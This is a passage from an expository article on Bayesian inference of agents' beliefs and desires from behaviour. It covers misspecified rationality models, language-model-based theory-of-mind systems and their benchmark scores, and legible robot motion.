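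Rawat and Rust explain the general difficulty by counting unknowns. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, complete knowledge of how often the agent takes each action in each state gives 20 independent numbers. The rewards alone can have 30 unknown values, and the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to can have another 270. Even if the observer knows the beliefs, many rewards fit equally well. For any function h that gives each state a number, the reward

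R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as R. The two can predict different behaviour once the transitions T change, so a perfect fit in one environment doesn't guarantee good predictions in another. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions can identify its rewards up to a constant.

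That remedy depends on knowing how the agent turns its desires into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that if the observer knows nothing about the agent's rationality, watching it in many tasks may not identify its preferences at all. An agent that wants to meet the tiger and always picks the worst option by its own standards acts the same as one that wants to avoid the tiger and always picks the best. Observers reject the first explanation because of their prior assumptions about people, not because of anything the agent does.

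If every mind that fits an agent's past actions would choose the same next action, an observer who only needs to predict that action can ignore the ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also focuses on prediction, examining which actions remain possible given what the observer cannot determine about the agent's model of the world.

### A wrong β

The observer can also go wrong by using a poor model of how the agent acts. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that in contrived cases, small errors in such a model can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so improving the model is usually worthwhile.

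The simplest error is to use the wrong β. With β = 0.5, the observer who knew that the loss was 100 assigned a probability of 0.94 to the agent having started with a belief of 0.8 rather than 0.5. With β = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.60, and with β = 2, the odds in favor of 0.8 rise to about 60,000 to 1. If the agent really started at 0.5 and opened the door by mistake, an observer using β = 2 would need an enormous amount of evidence to correct the error.

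Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In its simulations, overestimates did more harm than underestimates, and fitting β improved the results, especially when the simulated person made many mistakes.

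When β is set too high, the observer usually becomes nearly certain after one or two actions, then suddenly reverses. The observer can avoid this by estimating β from choices where the agent's beliefs and payoffs are known, or by giving β a prior and averaging over it. An observer who has to guess β should guess low. A single β may also be too crude for a person whose reliability varies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning a reward from people's choices between language model outputs, adjusts β so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less.

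### Short plans, slips and temptation

Many real mistakes follow a pattern that softmax choice leaves out. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent in a grid that plans at most four steps ahead. It goes to a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes softmax choice with full planning concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt the observer's inferences far more than any irrationality the observer knew about did.

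Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested whether people allow for such patterns. Their model uses the limited planner and particle filter of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and adds two kinds of mistake. The agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it did not intend.

In the first experiment, 18 people (after two exclusions) watched 16 paths through mazes with locked doors and judged which gem the agent wanted. In the second, 27 people (after five exclusions) each watched 10 of 16 attempts to spell a word with blocks. The model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86. The correlations were lower for a softmax model and for versions of the model that left out one kind of mistake.

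In one trial, the agent stacked "paer". People correctly took this for a misspelling of "pear", but the softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. The advantage did not hold in every case. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on maze paths that contained only slips, and the softmax model performed well on short-sighted block-stacking, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves.

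The softmax model fit best with β = 2 for the blocks but 0.125 for the mazes, the lowest value Alanqary and colleagues tried. At 0.125, an action that adds two steps to the route is about 78% as likely as the best one. A β that is very low, or changes greatly from task to task, often means that the model is treating a kind of mistake it cannot represent as random noise. The remedy is to add that kind of mistake to the model and check that predictions on new paths improve, since each addition also gives the observer another way to explain any path.

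Temptation can even reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues' model divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the agent discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. An agent like this can set out for the café, then stop for doughnuts when it gets near them.

Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three episodes in which an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the last time by a long route that avoided a doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. The 95% interval is 7 points either side of 54%, so the result is weak evidence that most people think the agent prefers the café. It is better evidence that people do not simply count choices, since counting would favour doughnuts.

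### A false model of how the world works

The woman on her way to lunch may be wrong about whether a shop is open. An agent can also be wrong about how the world behaves, such as how quickly a shop restocks. It then keeps making the same kind of error, even though it updates its beliefs correctly given its own model of the world.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer such a false model together with the agent's rewards. They assume the agent solves a POMDP with the right structure but possibly the wrong parameters. Their algorithm alternates between using its current parameter estimates to infer what the agent believed at each moment and adjusting those estimates to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs.

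One test of this used a simulated animal that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. Three steps after it empties the box, the true chance that food is back is 0.37, while the animal's estimate, before it looks at the light, is 0.44. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true probabilities would think it was returning too early, and might conclude that it was very hungry or didn't mind the effort.

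From 5,000 steps, the algorithm approximately recovered the agent's parameters, and its estimates of the agent's beliefs at each step correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs. The remaining errors were a version of the tiger problem. The estimated agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real agent did, but a higher penalty for pressing the button to open a box offset the difference. When Wu, Schrater and Pitkow simulated an agent with the estimated parameters, it chose actions, spent its time and spaced out its button presses much as the original had.

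The conditions favoured the method because the observer knew the structure of the task and saw everything the agent saw, and the agent was of the kind the method assumes. With a real animal, a sensible extra test would be to change the food rates or the effort of pressing and see whether the fitted model predicts how the animal's behaviour adjusts.

### Observers who take short cuts

The observer may also avoid the full calculation. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, look for inferences that are good enough given the computation they take. They collected 687 paths from 122 people who steered a figure through small mazes to an exit. In one condition, people saw the whole maze and a single exit. In another, they saw the maze with four exits, whose colours were hidden until the figure had a clear view of them. In the third, they saw the exit but only the part of the maze near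 the figure.

Three specialised models each assume one of these states of knowledge. A "full" model considers them all. The switching model starts by assuming the agent knows everything and adds up the surprise of each action, measured as −log of the action's probability. When the total passes a threshold, it picks whichever specialised model best explains the path so far and raises the threshold by half. The table gives each model's average total surprise, where lower is better.

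| Model | All visible | Exit colours hidden | Maze hidden | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows everything | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Agent knows only the maze | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Agent knows only the exits | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 1.4 |
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

Switching was about 13 times faster than the full model and predicted at least as well on average. The gain in accuracy is less impressive for two reasons. First, when the switching model ends on a specialised model, it gets that model's score for the whole path, including the moves before it switched. Second, the full model keeps separate probabilities for the agent's goal and for each kind of belief, so it loses the dependence between beliefs and desires. A joint model with equal prior weight on its 48 combinations of beliefs would score at most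 ln 48, or about 3.9, worse than the model that assumes complete knowledge, whereas the reported gap when everything was visible is 15.3. The study is good evidence that switching saves time, but much weaker evidence that full Bayesian inference predicts badly. It tested how well models predicted people's actions, so it does not show that human observers switch.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied human observers and found a bias towards plans that are easy to predict. Suppose an agent has walked 6 steps and could be making product X or product Y. X needs 6 more steps, for a total of 12, but another route would have taken only 10. Y needs 8 more, and the steps so far follow a shortest route to it. With β = 0.5, an observer who counts the 2 wasted steps gives X a probability of 0.27, while one who counts only the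 remaining steps gives it 0.73.

The full model uses the probability of the actions under each plan, P(actions | plan). The biased model replaces this with how strongly the actions suggest the plan, P(plan | actions), which depends on how much of the plan is left. Forty-seven people saw nine partly completed paths and rated how likely each of four products was. The biased model correlated with their average ratings at 0.92 and the full model at 0.77. The full model did worse when the agent still had more kinds of parts to collect, but the biased model did not.

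People noticed when an agent passed up a short cut in the simple mazes of the 2009 study by Baker and colleagues, but they may stop noticing when there are too many alternatives to check. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree, so we can infer little about everyday situations from the size of the difference. The full model was the better fit for some participants.

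### Choosing where to watch

An experimenter who can choose the environment can look for one in which the candidate minds act differently. Bayesian experimental design does this by calculating the expected information gain of each environment ξ:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

θ is the unknown mind, D is the behaviour the experimenter will see, and H is entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 when the answer is certain and ln n when n answers are equally likely. To estimate the EIG, the experimenter draws a mind from the prior, simulates its behaviour in ξ, computes the posterior, and repeats this many times. For the confident and bold agents, the starting uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69. Watching one episode with the tiger on the left has an EIG of 0.08, and moving the tiger to the right raises it to 0.52.

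*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) looks for environments that help an observer infer how far a simulated agent plans ahead (1, 2 or 3 steps) and how many facts it can remember (2 or 5). The agent faces a branching tree with hidden rewards. It loses 1 point for each reward it uncovers, then chooses a path. These settings give six possible agents, so identifying the agent with certainty would provide ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats of information.

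| Levels in the tree | Expected information gain | How often the most probable agent was the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.88 |

All six agents act alike in the smallest tree, so no amount of data from it could tell them apart. The best tree depends on the aim. The five-level tree gave the most information for five of the six agents, but the three-level tree gave the most information per click for four of them. Dubey and colleagues report that the smallest tree perfectly identifies the agent with the shortest plans and smallest memory. This is almost certainly an artefact of how the program breaks ties, because naming that agent every time would be right for one of the six, which gives the 0.17 in the table.

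They also trained a neural network to predict the EIG without repeating the full inference. It ranked the four trees correctly, but so did the rule "choose the largest tree", so this test doesn't show that the network is needed. The approach should matter more when the candidates differ in beliefs and desires, because a larger environment may then only give them more chances to act alike.

### Checking an inference

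- Look for the best rival. Change the assumed desires until a different belief fits the actions equally well, then ask what rules that combination out.
- List what the observer knew and what the modeller assumed, including the payoffs, the percepts and the link between the agent's beliefs and the truth.
- Repeat the inference with β halved and doubled. If the conclusion changes, report it as depending on β.
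- Find the steps that even the best candidate makes improbable. If they occur in similar situations, the model probably lacks a kind of mistake or a false belief about how the world works.
- Simulate agents whose minds are known and see whether the method recovers them, including some that break its assumptions.
- Predict behaviour in a new situation where the leading candidates disagree, and then observe it.
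- If the claim is about how people infer minds, compare the full model with a short cut on cases where the two give different answers.

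## Building the model from words and video

To build the food-truck model, Baker and colleagues had to write down the parking spots, the trucks, the effort of walking and the beliefs the student might hold. Little of that work can be reused for a florist in a market or a man looking for a salmon in his kitchen. Recent systems use language models to do part of this work, starting from a story, a question or a video. In some, the language model only describes the world, and ordinary planning code calculates how likely each action is. In others, the language model also estimates those probabilities, so its errors directly affect the observer's conclusions.

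### Test questions with right answers

Researchers mostly test these systems on simulated people. MMToM-QA has 134 videos, with written descriptions, of someone searching a flat for an object. A typical video contains about 36 actions. Half of its 600 two-choice questions are about what the person believes and half about what the person wants. MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about 225 episodes in which people interact. Hi-ToM uses short texts to test beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep. A program generates the episodes, so the questions have right answers and the benchmarks can test accuracy, which the food-truck experiments could not.

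Some MuMA-ToM questions are about whether one person meant to help another. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed what she told him, but was probably misleading him if she believed the magazine was on the table. As with the woman's lunch, the observer has to infer the belief and the desire together.

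### How AutoToM builds a model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the whole procedure for questions in ordinary language:

1. A language model lists what happened at each step of the story, including what the agent did or said.
2. Starting with the last step only, it proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that seems to bear on the question.
3. It suggests a few values for each variable, such as "she saw the damage" and "she did not", and AutoToM drops the very unlikely ones.
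4. It estimates each local probability, such as the probability of the action given a belief and a goal.
5. Ordinary arithmetic combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.
6. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds the variable that helps most. If that is not enough, it goes back one step in the story and repeats the process.

It scores each model M by

U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α is 0.02. The search stops when U reaches −0.693, the value for an even split between two answers if there were no penalty for hidden variables.

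In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model contains only her percept and belief, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. The model's score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, so the search continues. Adding her action and goal raises the probability to 0.97, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged. The score is now −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, and the search stops.

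The language model could produce that 0.97 by estimating that she would use the roses with probability 0.9 if she thought them fresh and 0.03 if she thought them damaged. With equal priors, the probability that she thinks them fresh is then 0.9 / 0.93. If the second estimate had been 0.3, the result would have been 0.75, and AutoToM would still have stopped, because with two answers and three hidden variables it stops once the probability of either answer reaches about 0.67. The rule measures only certainty, so the search also ends when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

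Starting from the last step saves a lot of computation. In one MMToM-QA question, a man who wants a salmon has searched the stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The last of the 23 steps is enough to give a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in there. On this benchmark, using every step took about 57,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 14,000 for the full method, which starts from the last step.

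AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its language model, answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Models with hand-specified variables reached 82.7%, so building the model automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. Always using a POMDP, instead of letting AutoToM choose the model, lowered the overall score to 72.0% but raised the MMToM-QA score from 75.5% to 79.8%. Specifying a POMDP is probably better when it is already known to suit the task.

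### Writing the planning problem

AutoToM relies on the language model for every local probability. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use it more narrowly in their system, LIRAS. The language model translates written instructions into objects, rules and actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. It also specifies the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs, and what the agent can see. The same model, which can process images, then reads each video frame one grid square at a time.

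The remaining steps do not use the language model. A planner estimates the value of each action from the written rules, a softmax turns these values into action probabilities, and an extension of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' particle filter applies Bayes' rule. The planner's values are approximate because its search is limited, not because they rely on a guess about people.

LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model. On the original food-truck scenes, its inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. Gemini alone reached 0.01 and 0.23, and o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, reached 0.52 and 0.45. Gemini scored only 0.03 and 0.19 when it was given the finished symbolic model but not the inference engine, so most of the gain came from the inference. Baker and colleagues' hand-written model had reached 0.78 and 0.91 on slightly fewer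 scenes, which suggests that building the model automatically made it less accurate about desires.

Ying and colleagues also changed the rules of the mazes with keys and gems, and collected new judgements from 100 people. In one maze, the agent heads for a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think gem B is the most likely goal. If keys are reusable, the same key also gives access to gem A, and people rate the two gems about equally. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way, while the plain models still rated gem B as more likely. Across all the mazes with reusable keys, LIRAS's ratings correlated with people's at 0.75 and o3's at 0.52, although o3 had a slightly higher correlation than LIRAS in two of the other four versions.

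LIRAS needs a lot of help with its input. The instructions listed the agent's possible actions and the grid size, and the system kept generating code until a version ran. Its image-reading method would not work on an ordinary video of a kitchen.

### Estimating the likelihoods

A planner needs explicit rules, which most everyday situations lack. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) therefore uses a language model to propose hypotheses about what the agent wants and estimate how likely each action is under each one. The program then applies Bayes' rule exactly. In the lunch scene, a language model might estimate that the woman would walk on with probability 0.8 if she prefers noodles and 0.1 if she prefers sandwiches. The posterior for noodles would be 0.89, close to the 0.87 from calculated values. If the estimates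 were closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, the posterior would be only 0.6.

Their main test resembles the food-truck task. An agent passes a Chinese restaurant, finds a Japanese one closed, and returns to the Chinese one although a Mexican one is open. The best explanation is that it likes Japanese food most and Mexican food least. Using GPT-4o, the method gave this ranking a probability of 0.48 among 20 hypotheses, while GPT-4o gave it 0.01 when asked directly. Over ten such paths, the method's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an optimal Bayesian model. Nobody ran this task on people, so the evidence that the method matches human judgement is indirect.

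On the goal questions in MMToM-QA, using text only, the method scored 67.5% with GPT-4, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But when the person described had a false belief, it scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. This is a serious weakness, since false beliefs are the main reason for using BToM.

The exact arithmetic mattered most for weaker language models. When Gelpí and colleagues had the language model compute the posterior too, several smaller models did much worse, but GPT-4o did about as well as before.

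*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for a robot that builds something with a person without knowing the person's goal. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, then rates how well each set of predictions matches what the person did. The robot uses these ratings as approximate likelihoods.

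### Better estimates over many steps

Small errors in the likelihoods add up over a long video. If a language model favours the wrong goal by a factor of 1.2 at each of 36 actions, the final odds are wrong by a factor of about 700. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, try to improve the estimates themselves. They train a small language model on 1,000 simulated household videos labelled with states, beliefs, goals and actions, then use what it learned to correct a much larger model:

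P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_trained(action) / P_untrained(action)

Suppose the large model gives opening the cabinet and opening the fridge a probability of 0.5 each. Training raises the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers its probability for the fridge from 0.6 to 0.2. The corrected weights are 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1 for the cabinet and 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 for the fridge. After normalising, the cabinet has a probability of 0.86. The ratio adds what the small model learned about searching a flat to the large model's general knowledge.

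The planner compares two explanations by summing the logarithms of their likelihood ratios over all the steps. The sum is exact, but the action probabilities used in it are estimates. The language model can also estimate the updates to the person's beliefs, which initially include every place the object could be and narrow as the person searches.

With both video and text, this planner scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA. GPT-4V, a plain model that accepts images, scored 44.0%, and people scored 93.0%. Without the correction, the large model, with 405 billion parameters, reached only 69.4% in the same planner, while the trained small model reached 75.7% by itself. Training on the right kind of behaviour therefore helped more than size did. In five new settings, including ancient Egypt and outer space, the full planner scored about 80%.

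### What "she thinks the key is in the box" means

An observer that has inferred an agent's possible beliefs can use them to judge sentences about what the agent believes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate each sentence into a formula with three parts: the operator "believes", the agent, and the claim the agent is said to believe. The formula is true under a hypothesis about the agent's mind if the claim holds in the world as that hypothesis says the agent believes it to be. The sentence's probability is the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which its formula is true.

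Suppose a player needs a key, knows which of three boxes it is in, and walks past box 1. She would do this with probability 0.1 if the key were in box 1, and 0.8 if it were in box 2 or box 3. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities for the three boxes are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The statement "she thinks the key is in box 2" therefore has probability 0.47, and "she thinks it is in box 2 or box 3" has probability 0.94.

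Ying and colleagues also tried a version in which every sentence starts with a probability of 0.5, however many possibilities it covers. If the key is not in box 2, she walks past box 1 with an average probability of 0.45, so the box 2 sentence now gets 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.45) = 0.64. The box 3 sentence also gets 0.64, although they cannot both be true. In an experiment with 100 people and 18 mazes, this version correlated with people's ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the version with equal priors over the possible worlds. People may have been rating how strongly the actions supported each sentence, without checking that their ratings were consistent with each other.

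The player in these mazes always knew where the keys were, so a sentence saying she believed a key was in a certain place was true exactly when the key was there. The experiment is good evidence that people use actions and goals to judge belief sentences, but it did not test false beliefs.

For a POMDP agent, whose beliefs come in degrees, the definition also needs a cut-off. In the lunch scene, the observer gave a probability of 0.71 that the woman's belief in the noodle shop being open was 0.7, and a probability of 0.29 that it was 0.2. The sentence "she thinks the noodle shop is open" therefore has a probability of 0.71 if it requires a belief above 0.5, and 0 if it requires a belief above 0.8.

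### Writing nested reasoning as a program

*memo* is a programming language for models of people who reason about each other. It does not read stories, so the programmer has to supply the options and their values, but it takes care of whose beliefs are whose. In outline, a memo program for the simplest version of the lunch scene is:

```
onlooker: thinks[
    woman: chooses(food in Foods, wpp=1),
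    woman: chooses(move in Moves, wpp=exp(value(move, food)))
]
onlooker: observes woman.move is {walk_on}
return E[ onlooker[ Pr[woman.food == {noodles}] ] ]
```

"wpp" means "with probability proportional to". The first "chooses" line gives the woman's possible tastes equal probability, and the second implements softmax choice with β = 1. The "observes" line updates the onlooker's beliefs by Bayes' rule. The last line returns the onlooker's probability that the woman prefers noodles, which is 0.87 with the values used earlier.

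A programmer can nest "thinks" blocks to any depth, for example to model what Zoe thinks Ali thinks. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Zoe meets Ali in a bar, infers that he probably works nearby, and uses that inference to decide where to look for him the next day. A single Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, cannot represent this because Zoe's choice depends on her own inference.

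memo also keeps Ali's actual bar separate from the bar Zoe thinks he chose, so a false belief leads her to the wrong place. If a programmer accidentally lets her act on Ali's real choice without knowing it, memo refuses to run the program. This prevents one kind of incoherent model, but it cannot tell whether the values in a coherent one are realistic.

### Explicit and plain models in late 2026

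Most of the scores above are from 2024 and 2025, and language models on their own have improved a great deal since then. Liao and colleagues published a newer comparison in October 2026 that includes PDDL-Mind and their own system, PIP-ToM. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard, and raises or lowers the scores in a Bayesian model according to whether the right character's record supports each answer. PDDL-Mind translates a story into PDDL and checks that each event is possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

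| Method | Language model | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 93.5 | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| Plain model | GPT-4o | 63.6 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| Plain model | GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 81.4 | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 92.6 | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

Plain GPT-5.4 matched people on the belief questions in MMToM-QA but did no better than guessing on the goal questions. It beat AutoToM with GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM and on Hi-ToM, where it scored 87.0% to AutoToM's 72.5%. Part of the apparent advantage of explicit models in 2025 was therefore due to the weakness of the plain models of the time. But GPT-5.4 did better inside PIP-ToM than alone on all three benchmarks, so explicit structure was still useful with a stronger model. GPT-5.4 is no longer the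 strongest plain model, and the gap may have narrowed since. PIP-ToM also has rules adapted to these kinds of question, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on new material.

Consistency is one of the main arguments for an explicit model. To test it, Liao and colleagues wrote 50 sets of four stories. In each story, a character sees an object in one place before it moves to one of two others, either in the character's view or out of it. GPT-4o alone, and AutoToM and PIP-ToM running on GPT-4o, almost always identified the object's real location. But GPT-4o identified the character's belief correctly only 57% of the time and AutoToM only 57.5%, compared with 98.5% for PIP-ToM. GPT-4o got all four beliefs right in 6% of sets, AutoToM in 18% and PIP-ToM in 96%.

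AutoToM can represent the character's percept as a separate variable, so explicit variables alone are not enough, probably because the language model has the whole story as input when it estimates the probabilities. When Liao and colleagues removed the separate records from PIP-ToM, it got 78 of the 100 beliefs about hidden moves wrong, and every error gave the object's actual location as the character's belief.

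Those 78 errors also show why traceability is valuable, because the researchers could trace them to a single missing part. A plain model's explanation of its own answer is less reliable. In the LIRAS study, Ying and colleagues found factual mistakes and illogical statements in o3's justifications, even when its ratings were close to people's.

The main arguments against explicit models are that they make errors and need a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or misses a variable that matters. It makes about 30 calls to a language model per question, which may be too slow for a robot working beside someone. PIP-ToM's adjustments are heuristic, so its final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. Calibration may not matter in a multiple-choice test, but it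 matters for a planner that has to weigh how sure an observer is.

A trained network can also represent an agent's beliefs and desires explicitly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to infer both from the paths of simulated pedestrians, then use them with the current path to predict each pedestrian's destination. A user can change the inferred belief that a place is open and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict it as the destination, though the effects were not simple. The network needs no hand-written likelihoods, but its training data must be labelled with the agents' true beliefs and desires, and such labels exist only in simulations.

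## Choosing actions that reveal a goal

In the lunch, tiger and food-truck examples, the agent acts as if nobody is watching. An agent that knows it is being watched can predict what the observer would infer from each action and take that into account when it chooses. For example, a driver may brake earlier than necessary so that a pedestrian can see that the car will stop.

Suppose an agent is heading for one of two goals, G1 or G2. The observer thinks the goals are equally likely and assumes the agent chooses actions by softmax with β = 1. The agent can go straight or start by veering left.

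| | Straight | Veer left |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if the goal is G1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total cost if the goal is G2 | 4 | 7 |
| Probability of the action if the goal is G1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the action if the goal is G2 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Observer's belief in G1 afterwards | 0.434 | 0.850 |

Going straight takes equally little effort for both goals, but it lowers the observer's belief in G1 because an agent heading for G2 has a stronger reason not to veer.

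If the agent is heading for G1 and values the observer's belief in G1 at λ per unit, going straight is worth −4 + 0.434λ and veering is worth −5 + 0.850λ. Veering raises the belief by 0.416 but lowers the rest of the value by 1, so the agent should veer when λ is greater than about 2.40. An agent heading for G2 has no such trade-off, because going straight has the highest value even before the observer's belief is counted, and it also gives the observer a higher belief in the true goal (0.566, compared with 0.150 for veering).

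### Three properties that can conflict

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish legibility from predictability, two properties of motion that roboticists had often treated as one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, put both in a single framework with a third property, explicability.

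- *Legibility* is P(true goal | actions so far), the probability that the observer gives to the agent's true goal. It is higher overall if this probability rises early.
- *Predictability* is P(actions | true goal), how well the behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. For an observer who may not know the goal, Sreedharan and colleagues use P(remaining actions | actions so far).
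- *Explicability* is 1 − P(none of the observer's hypotheses | actions so far). The "none" hypothesis is a random agent, which is equally likely to do anything.

An agent heading for G1 is more predictable if it goes straight and more legible if it veers. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) explains that efficient motion towards the true goal is both predictable and legible when that motion would be very unlikely under any other goal. This is the case in a corridor with one goal at each end.

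Explicability can also conflict with legibility. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the agent is random and 0.45 for each goal. Veering raises the probability that the agent is random to 0.26, while going straight lowers it to 0.06. The observer's belief in G1 after a veer is now only 0.63, and veering is worthwhile only if λ is above 4.51.

An example from Sreedharan and colleagues shows that explicability, legibility and predictability do not always occur together. An office robot is delivering coffee, and its manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. The robot can move only down, left or right, and it cannot revisit a square. A route that is shortest for both deliveries is explicable but not legible. A route that is shortest only for coffee is both explicable and legible. A detour that leaves just one way to continue is predictable, although it suits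 neither delivery. A very roundabout route that makes even less sense for mail than for coffee counts as legible if the manager considers only the two deliveries, but a real manager might think the robot was malfunctioning.

### Scoring a whole path

To score a path, Dragan and colleagues model an observer who expects efficient motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full derivation. The probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost, and the observer judges each goal by the cheapest way of completing the path from where the agent is now. If the agent started at S and has reached Q, this gives

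P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

where V_G(x) is the cost of the cheapest route from x to G. Suppose both goals are 10 away at the start, and the agent reaches a point 6 away from G1 and 8 away from G2. With equal priors, the observer's belief in G1 is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out. This observer would therefore believe in G1 just as strongly if the agent had wandered around for an hour first.

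The legibility of a path is a weighted average of the belief in the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the path, counts early moments more. Suppose a path has three points with weights 3, 2 and 1. If the observer's probabilities for the true goal at these points are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the path scores 0.60. If they are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, it scores 0.85. The predictability score is exp(−cost of the path).

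To find a legible path, the planner starts with the most efficient one and repeatedly changes it in whatever direction raises the score most. When two goals are side by side, the path bends away from the wrong one. Animators use the same kind of exaggeration, but here it results from raising the score, without an explicit rule to exaggerate.

### How people read the motion

Dragan and colleagues tested whether predictability and legibility conflict for people as well as in the model. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two nearby objects. For each of the three, they made one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

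To measure predictability, they asked people to imagine and draw the path they expected, then watch a video and rate from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The more predictable path scored 0.8 higher on average. This difference appeared for the point robot and the human arm but not for HERB, whose legible path matched expectations at least as well. (The paper gives an adjusted p-value of 0.28 for the human arm but treats the difference as significant, so this is probably a misprint.)

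In the legibility test, other people stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. A score that rewarded early correct answers averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variance.

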